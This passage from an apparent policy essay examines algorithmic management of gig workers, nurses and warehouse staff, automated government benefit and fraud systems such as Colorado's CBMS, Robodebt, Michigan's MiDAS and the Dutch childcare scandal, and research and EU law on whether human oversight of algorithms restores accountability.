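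Levy found that experienced drivers disliked electronic logs most, and that the monitoring drove some of them out of a job they had done safely for years. But truckers were already in a weak position before the logs were introduced. Their average pay had fallen from about $110,000 in 1980 to $47,000, which Levy attributes to deregulation and the decline of their union.

### Nurses who bid for shifts

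Nurses should be in a much stronger bargaining position, because many hospitals and care homes cannot find enough of them. Apps such as ShiftKey and Clipboard Health supply these employers with nurses by the shift. Katie Wells (2026), a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, told Congress on 9 June 2026 in her testimony, *On Call for America*, that two nurses can work the same hour in the same hospital through the same app for different pay. She also described apps that encourage nurses to bid against one another. On Clipboard Health, the lowest bid wins the shift, according to Fortune.

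The apps treat nurses as independent contractors, so the nurses get no paid sick leave. Some told Wells and her colleagues that they had gone to work ill. Since 2022, lawmakers in at least 17 states have introduced bills to regulate the apps differently from ordinary staffing agencies. ShiftKey supported a bill in Ohio that would exempt the apps from minimum wage law.

Wells relies largely on interviews from 2023 and 2024 for Fairwork, an international research project based in Oxford and Berlin, according to the AI Now Institute. Such interviews cannot show how common these practices are. Her concern that opaque pay "could" let apps set wages from nurses' personal data is reasonable but not yet established. The bidding alone is a problem, because nurses gain little from being scarce if each has to undercut the others without knowing what the hospital would have paid.

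Making Uber and Lyft drivers employees would give them a minimum wage and the right to form a union. But Dubal points out in her Equitable Growth summary, *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*, that the apps could still personalise pay above the minimum. She therefore wants to ban the practice.

### Injuries, flexible hours and favouritism

The best-known figures on injuries come from Amazon's warehouses, where scanners track how fast people work. A US Senate committee reported in December 2024 that Amazon's warehouse workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as other workers in the industry in each of the previous seven years. Amazon disputed the report. The comparison does not separate the effect of monitoring from that of robots or unusually large warehouses. The New York Times reported in 2021 that turnover among Amazon's hourly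 staff was about 150% a year. Such high turnover suggests that many people dislike the job, and it makes a union harder to organise because many supporters soon leave.

Software can also make work better. Keith Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that Uber drivers gained more than twice as much from the work as they would have under less flexible arrangements, because they could change their hours from day to day. Uber employed one of the researchers, but the result is plausible, since many drivers have children or other jobs. Dubal replies that flexible hours do not require contractor status. When one delivery platform reclassified its contractors as employees, the workers kept the flexibility they wanted.

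Some workers also trust software more than a supervisor. In a warehouse experiment at Alibaba, Bing Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, workers who got their tasks from a machine thought the process was fairer than those who got them from a person, and worked at least 15% faster. But pay can still be unequal without favouritism. Uber's pay formula ignored gender, yet its chief economist and his co-authors found that women earned about 7% less per hour, mostly because they had less experience on the app, drove more slowly and worked in different places.

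### AI in the office

Office workers used to have some privacy because no manager had time to read everything they wrote. Current systems can combine video, screenshots and keystrokes and give managers regular summaries, as Steffens told a House committee. *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto, 2026) argues that employers also use AI to redefine what counts as efficient. Executives at Meta, for example, told staff to use AI to work "five times faster". Mateescu and colleagues interviewed 21 labour experts for Data & Society in mid-2025. Their doubts about how much AI speeds up work are already dated, but a manager can set an arbitrary target even when the tools are good.

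AI agents give employers a new reason to record office work. A detailed record of how an accountant handles strange invoices could help train an agent to replace the accountant in that task. In a survey experiment in *Labor as Capital*, researchers told some workers that monitoring data might be used this way. Those workers were less willing to document their work and more likely to say they would evade monitoring. These are only stated intentions, but they suggest people see their knowledge as a source of bargaining power. Gray argues in *The Future of Workers and AI* that workers should help decide which data such tools learn from.

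Workers at IBM in Japan gained some influence over an AI system that the company used to help evaluate staff and decide their pay rises. In 2020 their union complained that IBM refused to explain the system. After a labour commission investigated, IBM agreed in a 2024 settlement to reveal the 40 categories of data involved, according to Fordham Law News. IBM kept the system, but employees who know which data it uses can challenge a mistake. Most gig workers have no union to bring such a complaint.

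### Strikes and small refusals

In "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people can refuse to work. They expect this check to fail when AI can do the work instead. Algorithmic management can weaken it earlier. If a driver turns down a trip, the app can offer it to another within seconds, so drivers have leverage only if many of them refuse. Organising them is harder when everyone gets a different rate. Some of the drivers Dubal met blamed themselves for earning less than their friends.

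Employers can also use surveillance to learn about a strike in advance. Steffens cited a study which found that Amazon had monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them private, for posts such as workers' complaints. But workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island voted in 2022 to form the company's first American union. Uber drivers won a case in the UK Supreme Court in 2021 that entitled them to a minimum wage and holiday pay.

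Strike figures do not show a general decline either. The United States had 33 large strikes and lockouts in 2023, the most since 2000. Many involved long-established unions, such as those of car workers and actors, so the figures are weak evidence about workers who have never had a union. A better test would compare how likely workers are to organise at similar workplaces before and after employers introduce monitoring.

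Surveillance may hinder small acts of disobedience more than it hinders strikes. A strike is public anyway, but a pharmacist who spends an extra ten minutes with a frightened patient against her manager's wishes relies on the manager not noticing.

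## How automated government decisions escape challenge

Government agencies also rely on staff who can use their judgement. A welfare caseworker can give a claimant who is in hospital another week to return a form. Many agencies have handed such cases to software, usually to save money. Legal scholars use the term "automated administrative state" for government agencies that decide benefits, taxes, policing or immigration cases largely by software.

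American agencies that make these decisions owe people due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that New York could not stop someone's welfare payments without holding a hearing first. The agency must give notice and reasons, and let the claimant reply before an impartial official who takes responsibility for the result. Software can undermine each of these protections even when nobody intends it to.

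### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

In 2004 Colorado began using a computer system called CBMS to decide who qualified for food stamps and for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), programmers wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into it over the next two and a half years. One rule denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in any law. The state took about two years to correct that rule.

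Claimants often could not tell what had happened to their benefits. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months, while similar systems in California and Texas ended some people's benefits with no notice at all. When the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) rejected someone, it might give no explanation beyond "Eligibility Denied". It also kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so even the agency's staff could not reconstruct the reasons.

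Citron describes a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then sleeps on the streets. Federal law treats her as homeless, which can entitle her to more food stamps, but Colorado's benefits system, CBMS, does not. Perhaps the caseworker entered the stay with her sister incorrectly, or a programmer excluded everyone who had stayed with relatives. The result may also depend on whether the caseworker classed her as a "beggar", a question included in the system although no federal or state policy required it. At a hearing she can prove where she slept, but she cannot show which mistake to correct, and the official in charge may assume the computer is right.

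It is also hard to say who is responsible. The caseworker accepted a result she could not check, the programmer never meant to make policy, and the managers may not have known the rule existed.

American law normally requires an agency to give a person a hearing when it judges that person's case. When an agency makes a rule for everyone, it must usually publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. The income limit for cancer patients was in effect a new policy for the whole state, but nobody had proposed it and the public had no chance to object. Citron argues that software lets agencies make rules and judge individuals at the same time, without the safeguards required for either.

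Courts are badly placed to fix faults in the software agencies use to decide benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the cost to the government of an extra safeguard against what a person stands to lose and how far the safeguard would prevent mistakes. Suppose a woman has lost $100 a month in food stamps, and an expert would charge $50,000 to find the fault in the software. No judge would order the agency to spend that much on her case. But if the same fault affects 5,000 people, it costs them $6 million a year. Citron objects that the test compares the full cost of an inspection with one person's loss. A class action can solve this, but only after someone has noticed that the cases share a cause.

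Citron wanted agencies to record how each decision was reached, test their software on invented cases and publish the code. She also wanted officials at hearings to explain why they relied on a computer's answer. Progress has been slow. Colorado still uses CBMS, and in *Reform the CBMS* (2025) campaigners called for changes to the system. Upturn (2024), a research and advocacy group, argued in a complaint that the Texas system Citron had criticised was still applying Medicaid rules incorrectly.

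### Agencies that lose their expertise

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, ask why an agency that cannot explain its own decisions should have the power to make them. Legislatures give power to unelected officials because they can adapt to individual cases and have expertise that politicians lack. For similar reasons, American courts long deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024.

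The main example is Arkansas, where until 2016 nurses decided how many hours of home care each disabled person on Medicaid needed, up to 56 a week. The state replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm because it was cheaper and, officials said, would not play favourites. The algorithm cut the care of a man with an amputated foot because he had no "foot problems". It gave a person with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same hours as someone with quadriplegia alone. Among the people who sued, care fell by an average of 43%, and some spent hours without access to food, a toilet or medicine.

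Officials admitted they did not know how the algorithm worked. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, worked out much of it by comparing the code with the cases of more than 150 people who had asked for his help. In court, he had the algorithm's designer recalculate one client's hours by hand, and the designer found a mistake. Courts eventually stopped the state from using the system. The Arkansas Supreme Court thought the agency had probably broken the law by adopting it without proper public notice, which supports Citron's view that such software makes policy.

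Calo and Citron blame automation largely on tight budgets and political hostility. They would keep agencies and have them adopt technology that adds to their expertise. Their argument works well against an agency that buys software it does not understand, but less well as a general theory of legitimacy, because if expertise is what entitles an agency to decide, a very accurate AI system might have a better claim than the agency's staff. Stone and Mittelstadt, in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, criticise much of this literature for confusing legitimacy with qualities such as expertise, accuracy and fairness. They draw on theories of the state based on consent, public reasons and democratic authorisation.

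### Poverty and secrecy

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues that governments try out automated decision systems on poor people, who cannot go elsewhere and have little political influence. In 2006 Indiana signed a contract worth more than $1 billion with a group of companies led by IBM to automate welfare applications. Claimants lost their personal caseworkers and had to deal with whoever answered the phone at a call centre. If they missed a call or forgot to sign a form, the state could reject them for "failure to cooperate".

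As Indiana automated its welfare eligibility decisions, it turned down about a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the previous three. Some of the increase may have come from more people applying as the economy weakened. Omega Young lost Medicaid after she missed an appointment because she was in hospital with ovarian cancer. She won her appeal the day after she died. The governor cancelled the contract for the automated system in 2009.

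In *The Black Box Society* (2015), Cornell law professor Frank Pasquale describes how companies and governments learn more and more about people while hiding how they judge them. Trade secrecy can also keep criminal defendants from learning how a program judged them. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes the case of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. A Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison after a program called COMPAS rated him high risk. Loomis could not examine the formula because its maker treated it as a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence, ruling that the judge had other reasons for it.

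Publishing a formula helps only if someone can understand it and has the power to act on what they find. The calculation behind Australia's Robodebt scheme was simple enough for a schoolchild to understand, yet it remained in use for more than four years.

### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment benefit every two weeks, and the law bases each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the welfare agency used annual income figures from the tax office and assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight. If that amount was more than they had reported, the agency could demand money back.

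Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then claims A$530 a fortnight for the other half. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Her annual income is A$26,000, so the agency assumes that she earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. Under rules like those of the time, she would lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar she earned between A$104 and A$254, and 60 cents for each dollar above that:

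0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = A$522.60

Mia therefore seems to have been entitled to only A$7.40 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights her false debt comes to A$6,793.80, and a 10% penalty would raise it to A$7,473.18.

Someone who secretly earned A$1,000 every fortnight would have the same annual income as Mia, so the average cannot show which of them cheated. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and few claimants have those. Among people with earnings, only about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit and fewer than 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income over the year, according to social policy researcher Peter Whiteford in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

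Before Robodebt, the agency also compared tax records with benefit claims, but staff investigated mismatches by examining the file, and they could require employers to provide information. Robodebt made claimants do this work, according to the official findings on Self-Employed Australia's page. Those who could not supply details contradicting the agency's figure faced a debt and possibly a penalty. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people having to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so someone might need proof of hours worked six years before. The agency sent debt collectors after some people and took others' tax refunds.

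Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. Claimants could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled several times that income averaging could not prove a debt. The agency accepted those decisions without appealing. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other claimants could not learn about them. The agency lost a few small cases but avoided a ruling that would have applied to everyone, as Galanter would have predicted of an organisation that goes to court often. The government did not concede Carney's point until November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court.

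A new government set up a Royal Commission in 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former judge. Its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, and Holmes called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The inquiry examined how officials had set aside doubts about the scheme's legality before the Cabinet approved it, and found that the projected savings were not real.

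The government cancelled the debts in 2020. In June 2026 a judge approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. The payment is part of the largest class action settlement in Australian history, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, well above the total it tried to collect. SBS News also reports that some victims went without food or died by suicide. Those owed compensation should receive it, free of tax, before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

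### Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan made a similar mistake from 2013 to 2015, when it used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. One of the system's methods spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter. The state sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. It then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times the amount, which it could take from wages and tax refunds.

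About 40,000 people faced such accusations. The state reviewed about 22,000 cases that MiDAS had decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

Harsh rules were a major cause of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and, if it found even a small mistake, often demanded all of it back. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to choose which claims to check. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who received a high-risk case got no explanation of the score, so they probably could not have explained it to the parents.

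The highest Dutch administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, who receive at least €30,000 each. An error rate like Michigan's would miss much of the injustice, because many parents had made a small mistake but faced a demand far out of proportion to it.

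In each case the government treated poor records or small mistakes as signs of dishonesty, and people had to defend themselves without knowing how it had reached its conclusion. None of this required advanced AI. Robodebt's central step was a division, and a clerk could have enforced the Dutch repayment rule by hand. If the agency had wanted to know when Mia stopped working, a current AI system could have identified this from her payslips.

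### US federal agencies since 2025

The US federal government has automated faster since January 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led at first, pushed agencies to cut staff and adopt AI. The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, traces the crisis to decades in which agencies lacked the technical resources and legal flexibility to modernise. It also reports that one state claimed its AI had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules.

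Court filings showed that DOGE staff used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. They gave it short descriptions of the grants, asked whether each had anything to do with diversity, equity and inclusion, and limited its answers to 120 characters. Anyone who asked for reasons would have learned little from such short answers. In July 2025 a federal judge blocked the cancellation of a group of authors' grants because it probably violated their right to free speech.

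In January 2026, Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, began a six-state trial in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments. A clinician must review each refusal, but the companies earn a share of the money that refusals save.

Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* applies an argument like Citron's to the Social Security Administration, which is centralising how it handles claims. The design of the agency's software affects how staff work through a case and which evidence reaches the file, so it can influence thousands of decisions, and what a judge later sees, without public notice or comment.

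Agencies are also merging their databases, and in March 2025 President Trump ordered them to share more records with one another. A 1988 law addresses one danger of this, mistaken matches, by requiring agencies to verify a computer match and notify the person before cutting benefits. Mistaken matches can also affect voting. The Department of Homeland Security linked its immigration records to Social Security data so that states could check the citizenship of many voters at once. Texas checked its 18 million voters in 2025 and found 2,724 possible noncitizens. In Travis County, home to Austin, about a quarter of the 97 people on the list had already shown the state proof of citizenship when they applied for a driving licence. Voters on the list could lose their registration if they did not reply to a letter within 30 days.

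Courts have disagreed about who may see the merged data. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff use Social Security records while a case about their access continued. The government admitted in January 2026 that DOGE staff had shared some of this data through an outside server without approval. In August 2025 a federal appeals court allowed DOGE access to records at three other agencies, partly because it doubted that the plaintiffs had suffered the concrete injury that *Spokeo v. Robins* requires. But in November 2025 a federal judge stopped the IRS from giving taxpayers' addresses to immigration officers, after it had already handed over about 47,000.

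These rulings mainly concern privacy and access. They do much less to settle how a person can contest a decision that an agency bases on merged records, especially if she does not know which database contained the mistake.

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have guaranteed notice, an explanation and human review for people affected by certain automated decisions. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that one of Elon Musk's companies had brought against the law, and within weeks the state cut the law back. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, blames the lawsuit and the threat of losing federal money. That pressure probably contributed, but legislators had already postponed the law in 2025 after industry objected.

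### The case for automated decisions

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is the best-known defender of automated government. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue that existing American law allows agencies to use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data instead of following rules that programmers wrote.

One obstacle is that courts dislike letting private companies make binding rules, since companies have interests of their own. Coglianese and Lehr reply that an algorithm has no interests and pursues only the goal set by officials, who can also change it or switch it off. For legal purposes, they compare it to a thermometer that a food inspector uses to decide how to store fish. Calo and Citron doubt that a goal for software to maximise resembles the guiding principle that Congress must give officials when it delegates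 power to them. They add that Coglianese and Lehr apply the legal test without asking why it exists. In their view, an agency's power is justified by its judgement, which it gives up when it hands a decision to software. The company that sells the software also has interests of its own, as the Medicare trial shows.

Coglianese and Lehr assess due process using the *Mathews* test, in which the error rate matters a great deal. In *Mathews*, where appeals had overturned 3.3% of decisions, the Supreme Court allowed disability benefits to be stopped before a hearing. Courts have rejected error rates of about 50% or more. They disagree about rates in between. One court called 19% "slight", while a dissenting Supreme Court justice considered 12% high. An agency can measure an algorithm's error rate on past cases before the algorithm affects anyone, which would be difficult with a caseworker. The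 agency could also delay each decision long enough for people to request a hearing, then count how often they win.

MiDAS and Robodebt would both have failed this test badly. Coglianese and Lehr's position therefore rules out the worst cases, as long as someone runs the test and the agency cares about the result.

A low error rate can also be misleading. Coglianese and Lehr suggest that courts would probably accept one below 5%. If software checks 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 are cheating, and is right about 96% of each group, it correctly accuses 960 cheats but also accuses 3,960 honest people. The overall error rate is 4%, yet about 80% of the people it accuses are innocent. A court should therefore ask how many of the accusations are wrong, as Michigan's reviewers did.

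Coglianese and Lehr accept that few claimants could cross-examine a machine-learning system, even with a lawyer. They suggest that independent statisticians examine it, probably before the agency adopts it. They concede that *Goldberg* might still prevent states from relying on such a system to end welfare payments.

The strongest argument for automating government decisions is that human officials can be very inconsistent. A 2007 study of American asylum cases found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 88% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 5%. Software would at least treat identical cases alike. Calo and Citron answer that it also repeats its mistakes in every case. Still, a programmer can correct a rule for a whole state in an afternoon, and nobody can correct hundreds of judges that quickly.

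Automation has also helped people claim benefits they would have missed. When Medicaid expanded, many states used food stamp records to find people who probably qualified and sent them a shorter form. NHeLP's *Principles for Fairer, More Responsive Automated Decision Systems* (2023) credits this with raising enrolment by hundreds of thousands. A mistake here usually means someone receives an unnecessary letter, so governments could reasonably automate approvals much sooner than refusals or accusations of fraud.

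Coglianese has since suggested that algorithms might serve democratic institutions more faithfully than officials do, but with less empathy.

### When officials are gone

Kulveit and colleagues would worry about software that follows orders faithfully, because they expect a state to become less responsive to its citizens once software replaces the officials who could refuse or soften an order.

Colorado fits this description best, since hundreds of policies changed without anyone choosing them. Robodebt fits less well, because ministers and senior officials controlled the scheme throughout and kept it going despite years of public criticism. Human officials do not always protect people. Dutch officials and judges enforced ruinous repayments for years, and many of them believed they were only applying the law.

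These cases also complicate the claim that states serve people mainly because states need their work. Benefit claimants pay little income tax and many have no job, so governments depend on them less than on most citizens. The claimants in these cases still won, with the help of lawyers, journalists, courts and elections. "Gradual Disempowerment" would call this explicit alignment, which seems able to protect people whose work the state does not need. But it was slow, and the claimants lived in societies where most other people still had economic power. It is unclear whether courts and elections would work as well if nobody did.

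Officials can also make a dispute public by refusing to cooperate. In February 2025 Michelle King, the acting head of the Social Security Administration, left her job after a dispute over DOGE's access to the agency's records. The Trump administration replaced her with Leland Dudek, an employee who had been helping DOGE, so her departure did not protect the data. But it made the news, and unions sued within a week. If software had controlled access to the records, DOGE could have obtained them without anyone outside the agency finding out.

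## Whether human oversight restores accountability

Governments that automate decisions usually promise to keep a person in charge of the important ones. Kulveit and colleagues' proposals for preventing gradual disempowerment likewise include rules that would require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may do alone. Oversight is attractive because it gives a claimant somebody to argue with and a court somebody to question, but it protects people only if the overseer can tell when the software is wrong and can do something about it.

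### What the policies assume

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them assume that people can oversee an algorithm effectively, but they rarely cite evidence for it.

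A restriction on "solely" automated decisions is easy to get around, because an agency can pay someone to click "approve". It also doesn't cover most of the controversial systems, which already leave the final decision to a judge or caseworker.

The Loomis case illustrates a different problem with discretion. Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider risk scores, but defended their use in Loomis's case by saying that the score had not changed his sentence. Green points out that this makes little sense, because the scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use them if they may not do so.

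None of the policies that ask for "meaningful" oversight defines it precisely. They broadly agree that the overseer should understand how the software works, consider other information and have the authority to disagree. These requirements are sensible, but the evidence that they improve decisions is weaker than one might expect.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

People who work with automated systems often stop checking them, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students flew a simulated plane, some with a computer that warned them of problems. When the computer failed to give a warning, the students who relied on it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. Later research found that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

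London's police tested live facial recognition in 2018 and 2019. Researchers who observed six of the tests found that officers considered 26 of the system's 42 matches credible but could confirm only eight as correct.

In several of the experiments that Green cites, explaining a model's recommendation made people trust it more even when it was wrong. In one study, people who could see how a model estimated the price of flats were worse at noticing its big mistakes, probably because they had too many details to look at.

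People also reject good advice. American judges often detain defendants whom a risk assessment recommends releasing. In Kentucky, judges' discretion was a source of bias. Alex Albright found that they were more likely to override a recommendation of release without cash bail for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate risk score.

Victoria Angelova and colleagues reported in 2023 that 90% of the judges they studied in a large American city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so some judges had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Such comparisons need care because a judge may also be trying to protect a particular victim, and a score for the risk of missing a court date doesn't measure that.

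A small rate of mistaken overrides can do a lot of damage. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer catches 60 of the 100 errors, but also overturns 10% of the correct decisions. She has fixed 60 cases and spoiled 90, so there are now 130 errors. If e is the software's error rate, h the share of errors she catches and f the share of correct decisions she overturns, she improves accuracy only when:

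h × e > f × (1 − e)

If the software is right 99% of the time and a human reviewer catches 60% of its errors, she must overturn fewer than one in 165 correct decisions to reduce the total number of mistakes. Her job gets harder as the software improves. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally, although some do more harm than others. If she reviews only refusals of food stamps, her mistaken overrides cost the state some money, while the errors she catches would have left people hungry.

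Many of the experiments Green relies on used students or online volunteers, who had little at stake. Studies of officials have had more mixed results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and reported in 2023 that they were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. Other participants in an earlier round had followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. The civil servants did not, perhaps because they were more careful after the recent childcare benefits scandal.

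### When people and machines do better together

The broadest evidence is Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People with AI did considerably better than people alone, but on average slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them helped when the people were better than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. Results were also better on tasks that involved creating something than on tasks that involved choosing between options, which is what most overseers do.

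A child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is the most encouraging example from government. Its staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. For a while, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. A later study of the hotline estimated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, whereas the gap was 9 points when staff made the decisions.

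The hotline workers could hear what the caller was alleging, which was information the algorithm lacked. A judge reading a risk score based on the defendant's file has less of an advantage, but can still do well. In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues published the results of a randomised trial covering about 1,900 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Giving the judge a risk assessment did not make bail decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with either the assessment or the language model they tested would generally have made decisions worse. Current language models are far more capable than the one tested.

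### Experiments with recent AI systems

Language models may be harder to oversee than risk scores because they give fluent reasons for their mistakes. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received correct advice from ChatGPT on six invented cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The second group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. The doctors could ignore the advice and consult other sources, so they met most of the usual criteria for meaningful oversight.

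In a 2025 trial with 92 American doctors, Ethan Goh and colleagues found that those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on treatment decisions than those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so the trial provides little evidence that the doctors were correcting its mistakes.

Hiring is closer to a welfare agency's work because it involves choosing between people. Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 Americans in 2025 to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants picked white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the system strongly favoured one race, they followed it about 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters, but experience may not solve the problem. In a larger experiment by the European Commission's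 research centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions, and they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as a fair one.

The hiring experiments are especially worrying for anti-discrimination law, because a person who reviews one application at a time can't detect a pattern of discrimination across thousands. The professionals might have done better if they had seen monthly figures on whom the system rejected.

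### Who takes the blame

Even an ineffective overseer changes who is held responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the overseer to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can be blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the company had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while that software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company.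 The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The driver bore some of the blame, since investigators found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a machine that almost never needed intervention, which people are bad at.

Operators are not always blamed for accidents, and they are most exposed to blame when an accident is sudden and public. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press and the lawsuits focused on the manufacturer. Elish thinks the delay mattered, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the software.

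In one government case, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in 2020 because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to buy and use the system were more responsible than the detective, though the detective should have checked where Williams had been.

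The threat of blame also affects decisions. If a judge releases a defendant against the software's advice and he commits a murder, newspapers will report her decision. If she follows the advice, she can cite the score in her defense. If she detains a defendant, nobody will learn whether he would have stayed out of trouble.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

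Courts have read Article 22 more strictly than its wording might suggest. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court found that the human role in Uber's dismissal of some drivers was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on the score, so a credit agency may still be covered by the rule even when someone at the bank signs the refusal. But someone usually has to complain first, and many people do not know that software was involved.

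The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that these would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The member states' compromise restored the prohibition but made the exception for contracts easier to use (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). Under the June draft (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, 2026), a company could automate a decision even if a human could also make it. A bank with plenty of loan officers could therefore use software alone to reject applicants, provided it met the other conditions.

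The member states agreed on their position in October 2026, but negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament agreed on its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and welfare, for human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For most remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

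These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In mid-2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late, and by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the delay from the opposite side to EDRi, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gives the EU more time.

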